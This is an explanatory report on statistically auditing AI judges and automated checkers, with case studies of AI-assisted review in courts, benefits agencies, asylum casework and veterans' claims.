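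Auditors also need to decide in advance how many labels to collect. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the sample size was fixed beforehand. An auditor who keeps adding labels until the result looks acceptable will overstate how certain the result is.

### Combining many AI verdicts with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to estimate the AI judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's result on the full set. Suppose the judge flags 13.5% of 10,000 decisions as wrong. People review 400 of the decisions, chosen at random, and find that 24 (6%) are wrong. The judge flagged 60 of the same 400 (15%), so it overstated the rate by 9 points. Subtracting 9 points from 13.5% gives an estimate that 4.5% of all the decisions are wrong.

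This is lower than the human figure of 6% because the sample happened to contain more flagged decisions than the full set did, which suggests that it also contained more wrong ones. But if most flags are false alarms, as in this example, the adjustment adds more noise than it removes. A refined version therefore gives the judge a weight, *λ*:

estimate = human rate + *λ* × (judge's rate on all decisions − judge's rate on the sample)

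A weight of 1 gives the simple version, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. For a checker with the error rates in the example, the best weight is about 0.28, which gives an estimate of 5.6%.

The gain depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. If people label *n* of *N* decisions, Arawjo gives the number of human labels that would be equally informative on their own as

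effective labels = *n* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *ρ*² is about 0.2, so the 400 labels are worth about 495. Arawjo considers a judge hardly worth using at or below that level. He recommends at least 0.4, where the simulations showed a gain of roughly half. Arawjo also advises collecting at least 30 human labels for each group being compared and choosing them at random. Labels that developers used to improve the judge's prompt should not count, because the judge will probably look better on them than on new cases.

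Dorner and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can do better than the weighted version, however many AI verdicts it uses. If the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, *ρ*² is at most 0.5, so the AI verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

For example, suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and its judge makes 100 mistakes. If the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also flags 100 right ones, half its flags are false, yet its verdicts make each human label as useful as 1.8 labels alone. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and flags 50 right ones, each human label is only as useful as about 1.25 labels alone.

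In tests on a knowledge benchmark and a set of chatbot comparisons, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models judged a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped slightly more.

The limit matters for scalable oversight because a judge will often be weaker than the system it oversees. It does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, it could in principle cut the number of labels needed to a quarter. The limit also applies only to estimating an overall rate, so a weak judge may still help find individual errors.

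### Random audits, planted errors and breakdowns by group

In a random audit, people review a random sample of decisions, including ones the checker passed. An audit of only flagged decisions measures false alarms but not misses. Random audits can reveal kinds of error that nobody expected, as when Worledge and colleagues re-read debt judgments the court had already granted. But they don't reveal errors that the auditors also overlook, and they are inefficient when errors are rare. At a 5% base rate, 300 audited decisions contain only about 15 wrong ones. If the checker caught 12 of these, its measured sensitivity would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

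Because violations are rare, Pinterest samples more heavily from content that has many views and that a separate model rates as risky, then weights the results to undo the imbalance. Dobi and colleagues report that adding the risk ratings made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. In a simulation, relying too heavily on the ratings made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide, because a few items carried nearly all the weight. An auditor could look for a checker's misses in the same way, although errors in items that the risk model rated low would still be scarce in the sample.

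Planting errors is an easier way to measure sensitivity, because the auditor can create 100 known errors instead of searching thousands of decisions for real ones. But it doesn't measure how common real errors are, and it tests only the kinds of error the auditor thought of. Suppose the checker in the example catches 95% of planted errors but only 60% of real ones. Using 95% in the correction formula gives about 41 wrong decisions per 1,000, of which the checker misses two. Using the real figure of 60% gives 70 wrong decisions, of which the checker misses 28.

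The type of audit affects which statistical method works. Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula remains valid when errors are more common in the labelled set than in ordinary use, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The formula therefore suits audits that use planted errors. Standard prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the error rates differ in this way, so it suits random audits.

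Breaking the results down by affected group can reveal errors that don't show up in the average. Suppose 90% of wrong decisions affect one group and the checker misses 15% of them, while the other 10% affect a second group and it misses 65% of those. Its overall sensitivity is still 80%. A sample of 100 wrong decisions would contain only about ten from the second group. The margin of error for that group would be about 30 percentage points, so auditors need to sample small groups separately.

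The same applies when the groups are AI systems. In a small comparison in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI judge gave outputs from GPT models an average of 3.85 and outputs from Claude models 3.56. People gave them 3.52 and 3.40, a gap of 0.12 compared with the judge's 0.29. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a way to correct for error rates that differ between parts of a dataset. But breakdowns reveal nothing about groups that nobody recorded, or about errors that affect every group equally. An auditor who compares many groups will also find some differences by chance.

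### AI judges compared with a single human reviewer

An AI checker's error rate is easier to interpret alongside that of the person it would replace. Dobi and colleagues compared AI judges with one trained reviewer who was not a policy expert, using labels settled by experts as ground truth. The table shows the AI judges' differences from that reviewer, in percentage points, for two of Pinterest's content policies.

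| Checker | Policy A: errors caught | Policy A: false alarms | Policy B: errors caught | Policy B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three AI judges | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

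Here an "error" is content that breaks the policy. On policy B, the AI majority nearly matched the single reviewer. On policy A, it caught fewer violations than the reviewer but raised fewer false alarms, partly because Pinterest had tuned the prompts to avoid false alarms. The majority of three people caught more violations and raised fewer false alarms than the single reviewer on both policies, so whether AI matches human review depends on which human process it would replace.

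Gemini caught the most violations, but where violations are rare, its extra false alarms would far outnumber the extra violations it caught. If 10 of every 1,000 items broke policy A, Gemini would catch 0.4 more of them than the reviewer and wrongly flag about 33 more harmless items.

Changing the setup altered the results as much as changing the model did. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the complete policy document, it went from catching 8.0 points fewer violations of policy A than the reviewer to catching 2.0 points more, and it raised 2.3 points more false alarms. An error rate therefore describes a particular model with a particular prompt, and Pinterest retests its judges when either changes.

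Pinterest's own staff wrote the study, which gives no confidence intervals for these differences and does not disclose the underlying error rates. The reviewer's false-alarm rate on policy A must have been at least 2.7%, since two of the models were 2.7 points lower. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real cases of a rare violation, so the test set probably contains harder cases than Pinterest's everyday content. Pinterest also sends a random sample of each day's items to human reviewers, and those reviews are a better source of error rates for correcting its daily figures.

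## AI review of court and agency decisions

AI can help courts and agencies review decisions in three ways. It can check a case against a list of legal requirements, summarise the file for the person who decides, or choose which cases get a closer look. A faulty check lets a bad claim through or holds up a good one, a faulty summary hides a fact from the decision-maker, and faulty selection sends reviewers to the wrong cases. The best evidence is about checking legal requirements and comes from the Los Angeles debt cases.

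### What the Los Angeles court missed

The 188 cases that Worledge and colleagues audited came from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lender. The auditors found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases and required an amended filing in 32%. In another 10%, they found that it should have reduced the amount because the creditor's request didn't match its original complaint. The most serious defects included claims that were too old and debts with no proof of ownership. One reason for an amended filing was missing evidence of the debtor's last known address.

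Four per cent of 188 is only seven or eight cases, so the true rate is plausibly anywhere from about 2% to 8%. If that range held for all 30,000 requests a year, the court would be granting roughly 600 to 2,400 judgments a year that it should refuse. Worledge and colleagues say the number could be more than a thousand.

The audit also gives a rough estimate of how often the court's existing review catches defects. Of 92 randomly chosen requests, six had defects serious enough to block judgment, but the court refused none of the 92 on the grounds the audit examined.

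### How the Default Assistant works

The assistant checks seven requirements, most of which it breaks into smaller questions. One requirement is that the creditor sued within four years of the last payment. The assistant checks whether the complaint gives a date for that payment, whether a sworn declaration supports the date, and whether the creditor filed in time. If any answer is no, the requirement fails.

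Software first converts the scanned filings to text, keeping the tables intact, and splits the text by page. For each question, a search then picks the four or ten pages that look most relevant. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies the quotations and tables it needs from those pages. The software looks for each one in the original filing, replaces the model's copy with the exact text, and discards anything it can't find. The model then answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining passages. The reviewer can open the original page with the passage highlighted.

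The matching step keeps invented quotations from reaching the reviewer, but it doesn't help if the search misses the decisive page or the model misreads a genuine quotation. The search rarely missed such pages in the cases the team used for development. The assistant also can't check whether a sworn statement is true. If a creditor swears to a debt that the defendant has already paid, the file may still satisfy every requirement.

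### The trial with law students

Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes with material the team designed with a court attorney. Each student reviewed 12 cases for up to ten minutes each. Some had the assistant's recommendations and citations, while others had only the files and the same checklist. The comparison uses 204 case reviews from each group, but 66 students reviewing 12 cases each would produce 792, so the experiment may have included other groups.

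Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it. The exact gain was 5.3 percentage points, or a relative increase of 6.0%, which is the paper's headline figure. Students with the assistant also reviewed requirements 25.9% faster, taking about 13 seconds less on each.

The table covers the five requirements that some cases failed. The number of defects caught follows from the catch rates in the paper.

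| Requirement | Defects | Caught without assistant | Caught with assistant | Rejections that were right, without | Rejections that were right, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 | 41% | 57% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 34% | 57% |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 46% | 49% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 | 30% | 57% |
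| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12% | 21% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students caught 75 of the 89 defects with the assistant and 67 without it, and six of the eight extra catches came from one requirement. The paper attributes the change on that requirement to one or two cases, but the rates it reports imply six. For the debtor's address, students caught one fewer defect with the assistant. Even with the assistant, between 43% and 79% of rejections were mistaken, depending on the requirement.

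The numbers are even smaller for defects that should block judgment altogether. Students with the assistant caught nine of 11, and those without it caught eight of 11. The false-alarm rate was 9% with the assistant and 18% without it. At the audit's 4% base rate, 1,000 requests would contain 40 such defects. Unaided students would catch about 29 and wrongly reject 173 sound requests. With the assistant, they would catch about 33 and wrongly reject 86. The result with the assistant is clearly better, but nearly three quarters of the rejections would still be wrong, so someone would have to check each one again.

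The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement. Adding a student raised accuracy slightly on six of the seven, but the gain was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually lower the performance of an AI that is better than they are. The citations may explain the difference, since confirming a date on a highlighted page takes much less time than finding it in 55 pages.

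Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but still showed some automation bias. Across several requirements, they accepted a few wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students had judged correctly. The gains from accepting correct recommendations outweighed these losses.

Worledge and colleagues also tested the assistant on its own for bias by replacing defendants' names with names associated with different races and genders. Across 155 cases, average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. The test did not change addresses or spending records, which can also reveal a defendant's race or gender.

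### Whether the court would see the same gains

The students were new to the task, but court staff may have handled hundreds of cases. Experienced staff might spot the assistant's mistakes more easily or benefit less from its help. They might also come to trust it too much or too little after months of use, which a four-hour session can't show.

Time pressure could matter even more. The figures per requirement imply that unaided students spent nearly six minutes on a case and assisted students a little over four. Court attorneys average four minutes and have more requirements to verify. Under that pressure, they might miss more defects without the assistant, which would increase its benefit. But they might also accept its recommendations without opening the citations, and their accuracy would then fall towards that of the assistant alone.

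The unaided students were also far stricter than the court, catching eight of the 11 most serious defects when the court had granted judgment in every case. Both groups had extra time and an explicit checklist, which is not part of the court's standard procedure, so those two changes might prevent many wrong judgments without any AI. The trial had no group working under the court's normal conditions, so it can't separate the effect of these changes from the assistant's.

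Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court. The study will need far more than 11 serious defects to measure the catch rate for them well. If 4% of cases have a serious defect, it would take about 2,500 cases to find 100.

### When the check requires legal reasoning

Most of the Los Angeles requirements concern whether a particular fact appears in the file. The students did worst on the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning to check, and the assistant didn't help them catch more defects in it.

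*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025), a Polish study, found a similar divide. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, on the 2025 exam that candidates must pass to join the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models had the same time limits as human candidates, but they also had access to a database of laws and rulings that the humans didn't have.

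Before the exam, the researchers tested the models on extracting formal facts from 101 of the Chamber's cases, such as when the appeal arrived and what fee the appellant had paid. GPT-4.1 was right about 98% of the time. This is a strong result, but on some questions nearly all the cases had the same answer. Only 4% of the appeals were late, for example, so a system that marked every appeal as on time would have been right 96% of the time on that question.

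Finding the relevant law was harder. GPT-4.1 scored 74% on the exam's multiple-choice questions with the researchers' most elaborate search system and 72% without search. The examiners expected a person with the full legal texts to get every question right.

In the written part, candidates had to draft a reasoned judgment. To pass, they needed at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. All three models failed. Their drafts cited provisions that were irrelevant or did not exist, and GPT-4.1's draft also misidentified the legal issue.

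The researchers then asked another model, GPT-4o, to grade the same three drafts using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis.

| Draft written by | Total from committee | Total from GPT-4o | Use of law, committee | Use of law, GPT-4o (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o therefore passed three failing judgments by a wide margin. Its scores for the best and worst differed by only five points, compared with 29 for the committee. Its language marks for the two stronger drafts were within a point of the committee's. The drafts looked professional, and at first they seemed legally sound even to the examiners.

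The experiment covers one grader, one prompt and three drafts about a single case, so it can't give a reliable false acceptance rate. The exam scores are probably a poor guide to what today's systems could do, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models from 2025, and current models reason much better. But the grading failure is a warning about using AI graders for legal work, because good criteria and a model answer did not prevent it. Before relying on a newer grader, a court could give it judgments that experts have already failed and count how many it passes.

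### Checking disability decisions

Since 2017, the US Social Security Administration has used software called Insight to check disability decisions. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, explain that Insight looks for about 30 kinds of problem. It extracts the findings from a written decision, combines them with the agency's records and applies fixed rules and statistical models. For example, if a decision relies on a rule for people of a certain age, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth. Hearing office staff run it on draft decisions, and appeals office staff run it on decisions already issued. It points out possible errors but doesn't recommend an outcome.

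The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases in the appeals office. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. Senior reviewers returned 12.6% of Insight users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of non-users' cases. Cases also moved 4.7 days faster with Insight.

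These differences don't prove that the software caused the improvement. Analysts chose whether to use it, and more careful analysts may have been more eager to. The cases may also have differed, since Insight couldn't process dismissals or decisions that partly favoured the claimant. A higher count of recorded errors could also include more false alarms.

A second study checked two types of Insight flag and found that more than 86% were correct. That share is much higher than the students achieved in Los Angeles, but it covers only two kinds of problem and leaves out the errors Insight missed. Of the staff the Inspector General surveyed, 274 had used Insight; 80% of them considered its flags accurate and 74% found them useful. One reported that Insight had not flagged legal errors in a decision. Users notice a missed error only if they find it some other way, so their satisfaction is weak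 evidence of what share of errors Insight catches.

Hearing offices used the software to try to correct mistakes before issuing decisions, so that the appeals office would send fewer cases back. The Inspector General couldn't determine whether fewer cases came back, because SSA had not tracked them or compared decisions written with and without the software. The appeals office had stopped updating its own performance reports after five months because updating them by hand took too much work.

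The rollout could have introduced a systematic bias in two ways. SSA's policy office had not reviewed the flags, so any misreading of policy in them would have affected every decision Insight checked. Hearing offices also at first required Insight only for decisions fully in the claimant's favour. Awards therefore got an automatic check that refusals did not, although a refused claimant could still appeal.

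The Social Security Administration (SSA) accepted the Inspector General's recommendations to measure Insight's results and have the policy office review its flags. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues wrote that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and returned cases were still limited. SSA continued to list Insight in its inventory of AI tools (Social Security Administration, 2024). The *Phase One Report* (Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits, 2025) called for independent evaluation and continuous monitoring of AI in the agency's programmes.

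### Summarising asylum interviews

In the UK, the Home Office has tested an AI tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. A caseworker still decides each claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript. It found no sign that the tool made decisions better or worse.

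However, technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with a full specialist review, which would be expensive to continue for every case. Without that review, about one in 11 summaries reaching caseworkers would be inaccurate or incomplete, in addition to any whose faults the specialists missed.

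The test of decision quality was also weak. Staff reassessed a sample of decisions, and a similar share passed in both groups, but the evaluation doesn't give the sample size. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Even if staff had reassessed every case and about 80% had passed, the margin of error on the difference would have been about nine percentage points. A smaller sample would have had a wider margin, so the pilot could have missed a sizeable drop in quality caused by the tool. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people with automation bias don't necessarily notice it.

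Unlike the Default Assistant, the tool did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said their absence limited the time they saved. References would let a caseworker check the statements in a summary, but would not help them find omissions. If an applicant mentioned a threat once on page 40 and the summary left it out, only someone reading the transcript would notice. Reading every transcript in full would use up much of the time the tool is meant to save.

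Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summaries of interviews with applicants whose first language isn't English may be less accurate. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledged it had too few cases to test every group. It declined to release its assessment of the tool's effect on equality, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*.

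A second tool searches and summarises official information about conditions in applicants' home countries. It saved an estimated 37 minutes per case, though caseworkers must open the full document before relying on it. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. This tool is now available to all asylum caseworkers, according to Open Rights Group. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister said the interview summaries had "not yet been rolled out operationally". Open Rights Group says the project planned to use ChatGPT-4, which is now several generations old. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the 9% figure would no longer apply and the Home Office would have to measure the rate again.

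Applicants could catch some errors themselves, since they know what they said. But SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* reports that the Home Office doesn't tell them when it uses these tools. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law service, both tools give the decision-maker new text instead of just organising the original evidence, and this could allow applicants to challenge decisions in court.

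### Choosing which cases to review

Choosing which cases to review can affect decisions even if the review itself doesn't change, because an error in a case that nobody opens will stand. The risk is smaller when every case is eventually reviewed. SSA's appeals office used a model to estimate which claimants were likely to win, and moved their cases forward in the queue. The model predicted awards in about 10% of cases, when the usual rate was 2.5% to 3%. Its mistakes changed how long people waited, but Glaze and colleagues say the office hid the predictions from the staff deciding the cases to avoid influencing them.

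IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that helps select which claims to review for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. DWP says that staff will make all the decisions. That protects claimants from losing money solely because of the model's output, but not from unnecessary reviews. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant describes the effect of repeated reviews, which she says continued although DWP knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. An unnecessary review can therefore do serious harm even when the reviewer reaches the right decision.

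DWP has disclosed little about how accurate or fair its models are. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed by characteristics such as age, disability and race. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gave none of the rates and said that DWP doesn't use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That statement is compatible with the November test, because choosing a claim for review is different from referring it for a fraud investigation.

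The evidence about earlier models is also thin. Officials told MPs that the AI DWP was developing to find fraud and error contained bias but was still at an early stage of learning, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy*. After MPs published a critical report in early 2025, the department said its use of machine learning was nothing to worry about, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. Claimants cannot tell from either statement which groups the bias affects or by how much.

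An older DWP model looks for suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. In a letter to MPs, DWP said that over three years staff had rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had marked as high risk, saving less than £5 million directly. To calculate the model's error rates, DWP would also need to know how many flagged requests staff cleared and how many fraudulent requests the model missed.

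Bias can also grow if a model learns from past reviews. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrong, and staff review a random 10% of the first group's claims and 20% of the second's. They will find about 50 errors in the first group and 100 in the second. A model trained on those totals, without allowing for the number of reviews, would rate the second group as twice as risky and select even more of its claims for review. The extra errors found there would then seem to confirm the rating.

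Checking some of the cases that a model did not select can reveal what it misses. Möller (2026) did this in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* for a system that chose web pages for expert review. A model re-examined 300 pages that the system had given low priority and found a possible problem on 100 of them. Möller had deliberately picked riskier pages and no person confirmed the problems, so the result isn't a miss rate. A random audit would suit a benefits agency better, provided that staff reviewed the sampled claims alongside the selected ones without knowing which were which. The sampled claimants would also have to go through a review, so the agency would need to keep the sample small and exclude people whom a review could seriously harm.

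## Officials who check automated recommendations

In many public offices, software makes or shapes the first decision and an official checks it. To stop a wrong recommendation, the official has to look at other evidence, notice that it contradicts the recommendation, and then reject the recommendation. Suppose an official opens the underlying file in 60% of cases, notices 70% of the errors in those cases, and acts on 80% of the errors they notice. They will stop only about a third of the wrong recommendations (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.34), even though they succeed at each step more than half the time.

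Working conditions affect each step. An official with less time opens fewer files, and if the share opened falls from 60% to 30%, the share of errors stopped falls to 17%. An official who sees only the software's summary can't notice what it left out. Disagreeing often requires a written justification or a supervisor's approval, or means missing a production target. If only one kind of disagreement has these consequences, the errors that get through will tend to go in the same direction. Because feeling accountable makes people check more, *Computer Says No* (2021) suggests putting officials in direct contact with the people their decisions affect.

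### Call workers who caught wrong scores

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from public records. If the model rates the risk of a child being placed outside the home at 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker then needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

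For a time, a software fault fed the model some wrong inputs, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to test whether workers could tell when a score was wrong. The paper compared the score shown with the score the model should have produced, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate.

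Workers investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. Later visits supported these choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they investigated whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

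But the corrections were uneven. Workers responded much more clearly to scores that were too low than to scores that were too high, which they noticeably discounted only at the top of the scale. They also investigated more than half of the families who were given the mandatory label by mistake. This doesn't prove that they deferred to the label, because the correct score may have been just below the threshold, or the call itself may have justified a visit. The study also treats the model's intended score as correct, although it is only a prediction.

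The county's workers were well placed to catch errors in the score. They had heard the call, and they could open the records that supplied the model's inputs, which still held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so people who have only ever worked with it might do worse. The software showed the score without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault sooner but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

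### Judges who depart from risk scores

American judges often see a risk score when they decide whether to release someone awaiting trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw the recommendation of a widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment. The tool recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from the experiment. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often the judge's decision differed from the recommendation.

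| Tool's recommendation | Judge decided otherwise, recommendation hidden | Judge decided otherwise, recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Release without a deposit | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge slightly more likely to follow it, but the judge still rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail.

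It is hard to measure whether those departures were right, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it. Random assignment partly solves this problem. Both groups of cases contain, on average, the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble, so that unknown share cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the recommendation did not change the judge's error rate. Following the tool in every case would have produced significantly more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, because the tool recommended cash bail too often for people who would not have offended. The judge's departures from it therefore did no harm overall in this county.

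The result fits the wider literature. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in criminal courts and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence about when overriding them helps. Judges may have information that the software lacks, such as whether a defendant has shown remorse, but fatigue or a defendant's manner can also sway them. In one study of 62 judges, only some outperformed the algorithm.

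The scores are also fairly weak predictors. In studies of six pretrial tools, the tools ranked a person who went on to reoffend or miss court above one who didn't between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A high override rate is less worrying when the advice is this uncertain. Officials can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public and US military cadets both rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

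### Following advice when it fits a stereotype

An official who follows even-handed advice selectively can still make unequal decisions. Following advice more readily because it matches a stereotype is called selective adherence. Two experiments tested for it by showing people a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted the prediction. Participants did not defer more to an algorithm's prediction than to a human expert's. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This effect did not differ significantly between the algorithm's predictions and the expert's.

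The same researchers later tested Dutch civil servants and found no selective adherence. They suggested that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the bias depends partly on what officials have recently heard about, and the results of a single test of an agency's staff may soon be out of date.

Field evidence is mixed too. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of bail in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely, and the racial gap in incarceration widened after the tool was introduced. In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers investigated a slightly smaller share of Black children's cases and a slightly larger share of white children's. An overall override rate would not show these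 differences, so an agency has to count overrides by group and by whether officials were stricter or more lenient than the tool recommended.

### Automation in US veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses software at several stages of deciding claims for disability and death benefits. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that employees say an automated tool meant to speed up reviews makes mistakes that can delay benefits or cause them to be denied. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that a member of Congress had relayed similar complaints in July.

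One of VA's main tools, Automated Decision Support, searches a veteran's file and federal records, then compiles a summary sheet for the employee who decides the claim. It now covers more than 170 diagnostic codes, according to the military news site The War Horse. The sheet can influence the decision by leaving evidence out, even though it doesn't recommend one. A former claims rater told The War Horse that the tool was "hit or miss" and that he often had to find what it had missed. VA has indefinitely paused development of software that would propose a rating for staff to approve.

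Audits support part of the complaint. An early version of the project automated evidence-gathering for claims of worsening high blood pressure. *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), a review by VA's Office of Inspector General, found that staff had decided 16 of 60 sampled claims (27%) inaccurately. Some summary sheets were incomplete, but the review attributed the errors mainly to confusing guidance for staff. VA has since changed the software, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025.

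Time pressure gives staff a reason not to look past the sheet. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (2026) reports that employees can lose their jobs for missing production targets but face less pressure over accuracy. A lawyer who represents veterans told NOTUS that some staff have an incentive to approve whatever the AI says is good. This is an outsider's allegation, but a human approver has failed in a similar way. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) examines a tip that an employee in Philadelphia was "blindly" approving hundreds of decisions a day. At 200 a day, an eight-hour shift leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. Task & Purpose reported that quality reviewers had looked at less than 1% of that employee's work.

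VA's figures show accuracy falling after spring 2022 and partly recovering since:

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual medical issues decided correctly | About 97% in spring 2022, later falling to 90% | 94% |
| Whole claims free of error | About 79% in 2024 | About 83% |
| Claims denied | 35% in fiscal year 2024 | 39% in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026 |
| Claims waiting more than 125 days | Over 400,000 in March 2024 | About 70,000 |

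The denial figures come from internal data that NOTUS obtained and run through December 2025. VA's accuracy figures may be too favourable. An inspector general official told NOTUS that VA's reviewers use a limited checklist and that her own auditors find a higher error rate. The number of pending second reviews has also doubled since January 2025. But more decisions produce more requests for review even if accuracy stays the same, and a VA official told Congress that the appeal rate had held steady at about 11%.

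None of these trends can show how automation affected accuracy. VA hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and many were still learning the job when accuracy fell. It later lost about 2,400 processors, required overtime and pushed for faster decisions while it expanded the software. To separate these causes, VA could randomly withhold the summary sheet from some claims, then have reviewers check the decisions against the full files without knowing which claims had the sheet.

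### Death benefits granted without an official

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) grants some claims without involving an official. When a veteran dies of a condition linked to military service, the family can claim a monthly payment. Since 2020, VA has used software that reads the scanned documents for these claims and applies fixed rules. The software can grant the benefit, authorise payment and send the letter. If it can't grant a claim, it passes the claim to staff, so it never refuses one by itself.

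VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of about 8,100 automated grants from the year to August 2024. It estimated that at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural defect, though the evidence still justified most of the grants. Decisions commonly listed only the death certificate as evidence, and letters commonly left out findings in the family's favour, which bind later decision-makers. At least 190 decisions, or about 2%, led to improper payments totalling at least $2.7 million. In some of these, the software granted the benefit for a death unrelated to military service or did not verify that the claimant was eligible.

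The checks on the software were weaker than the checks on staff. VA reviewed automated decisions with a separate checklist, which covered whether the software had worked as designed and reached the right outcome, but not whether the decision listed the evidence properly or the letter met all the legal requirements. An analyst had reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, but VA closed the report that month without fixing the problem. The auditors found similar errors in 20 more decisions from autumn 2025.

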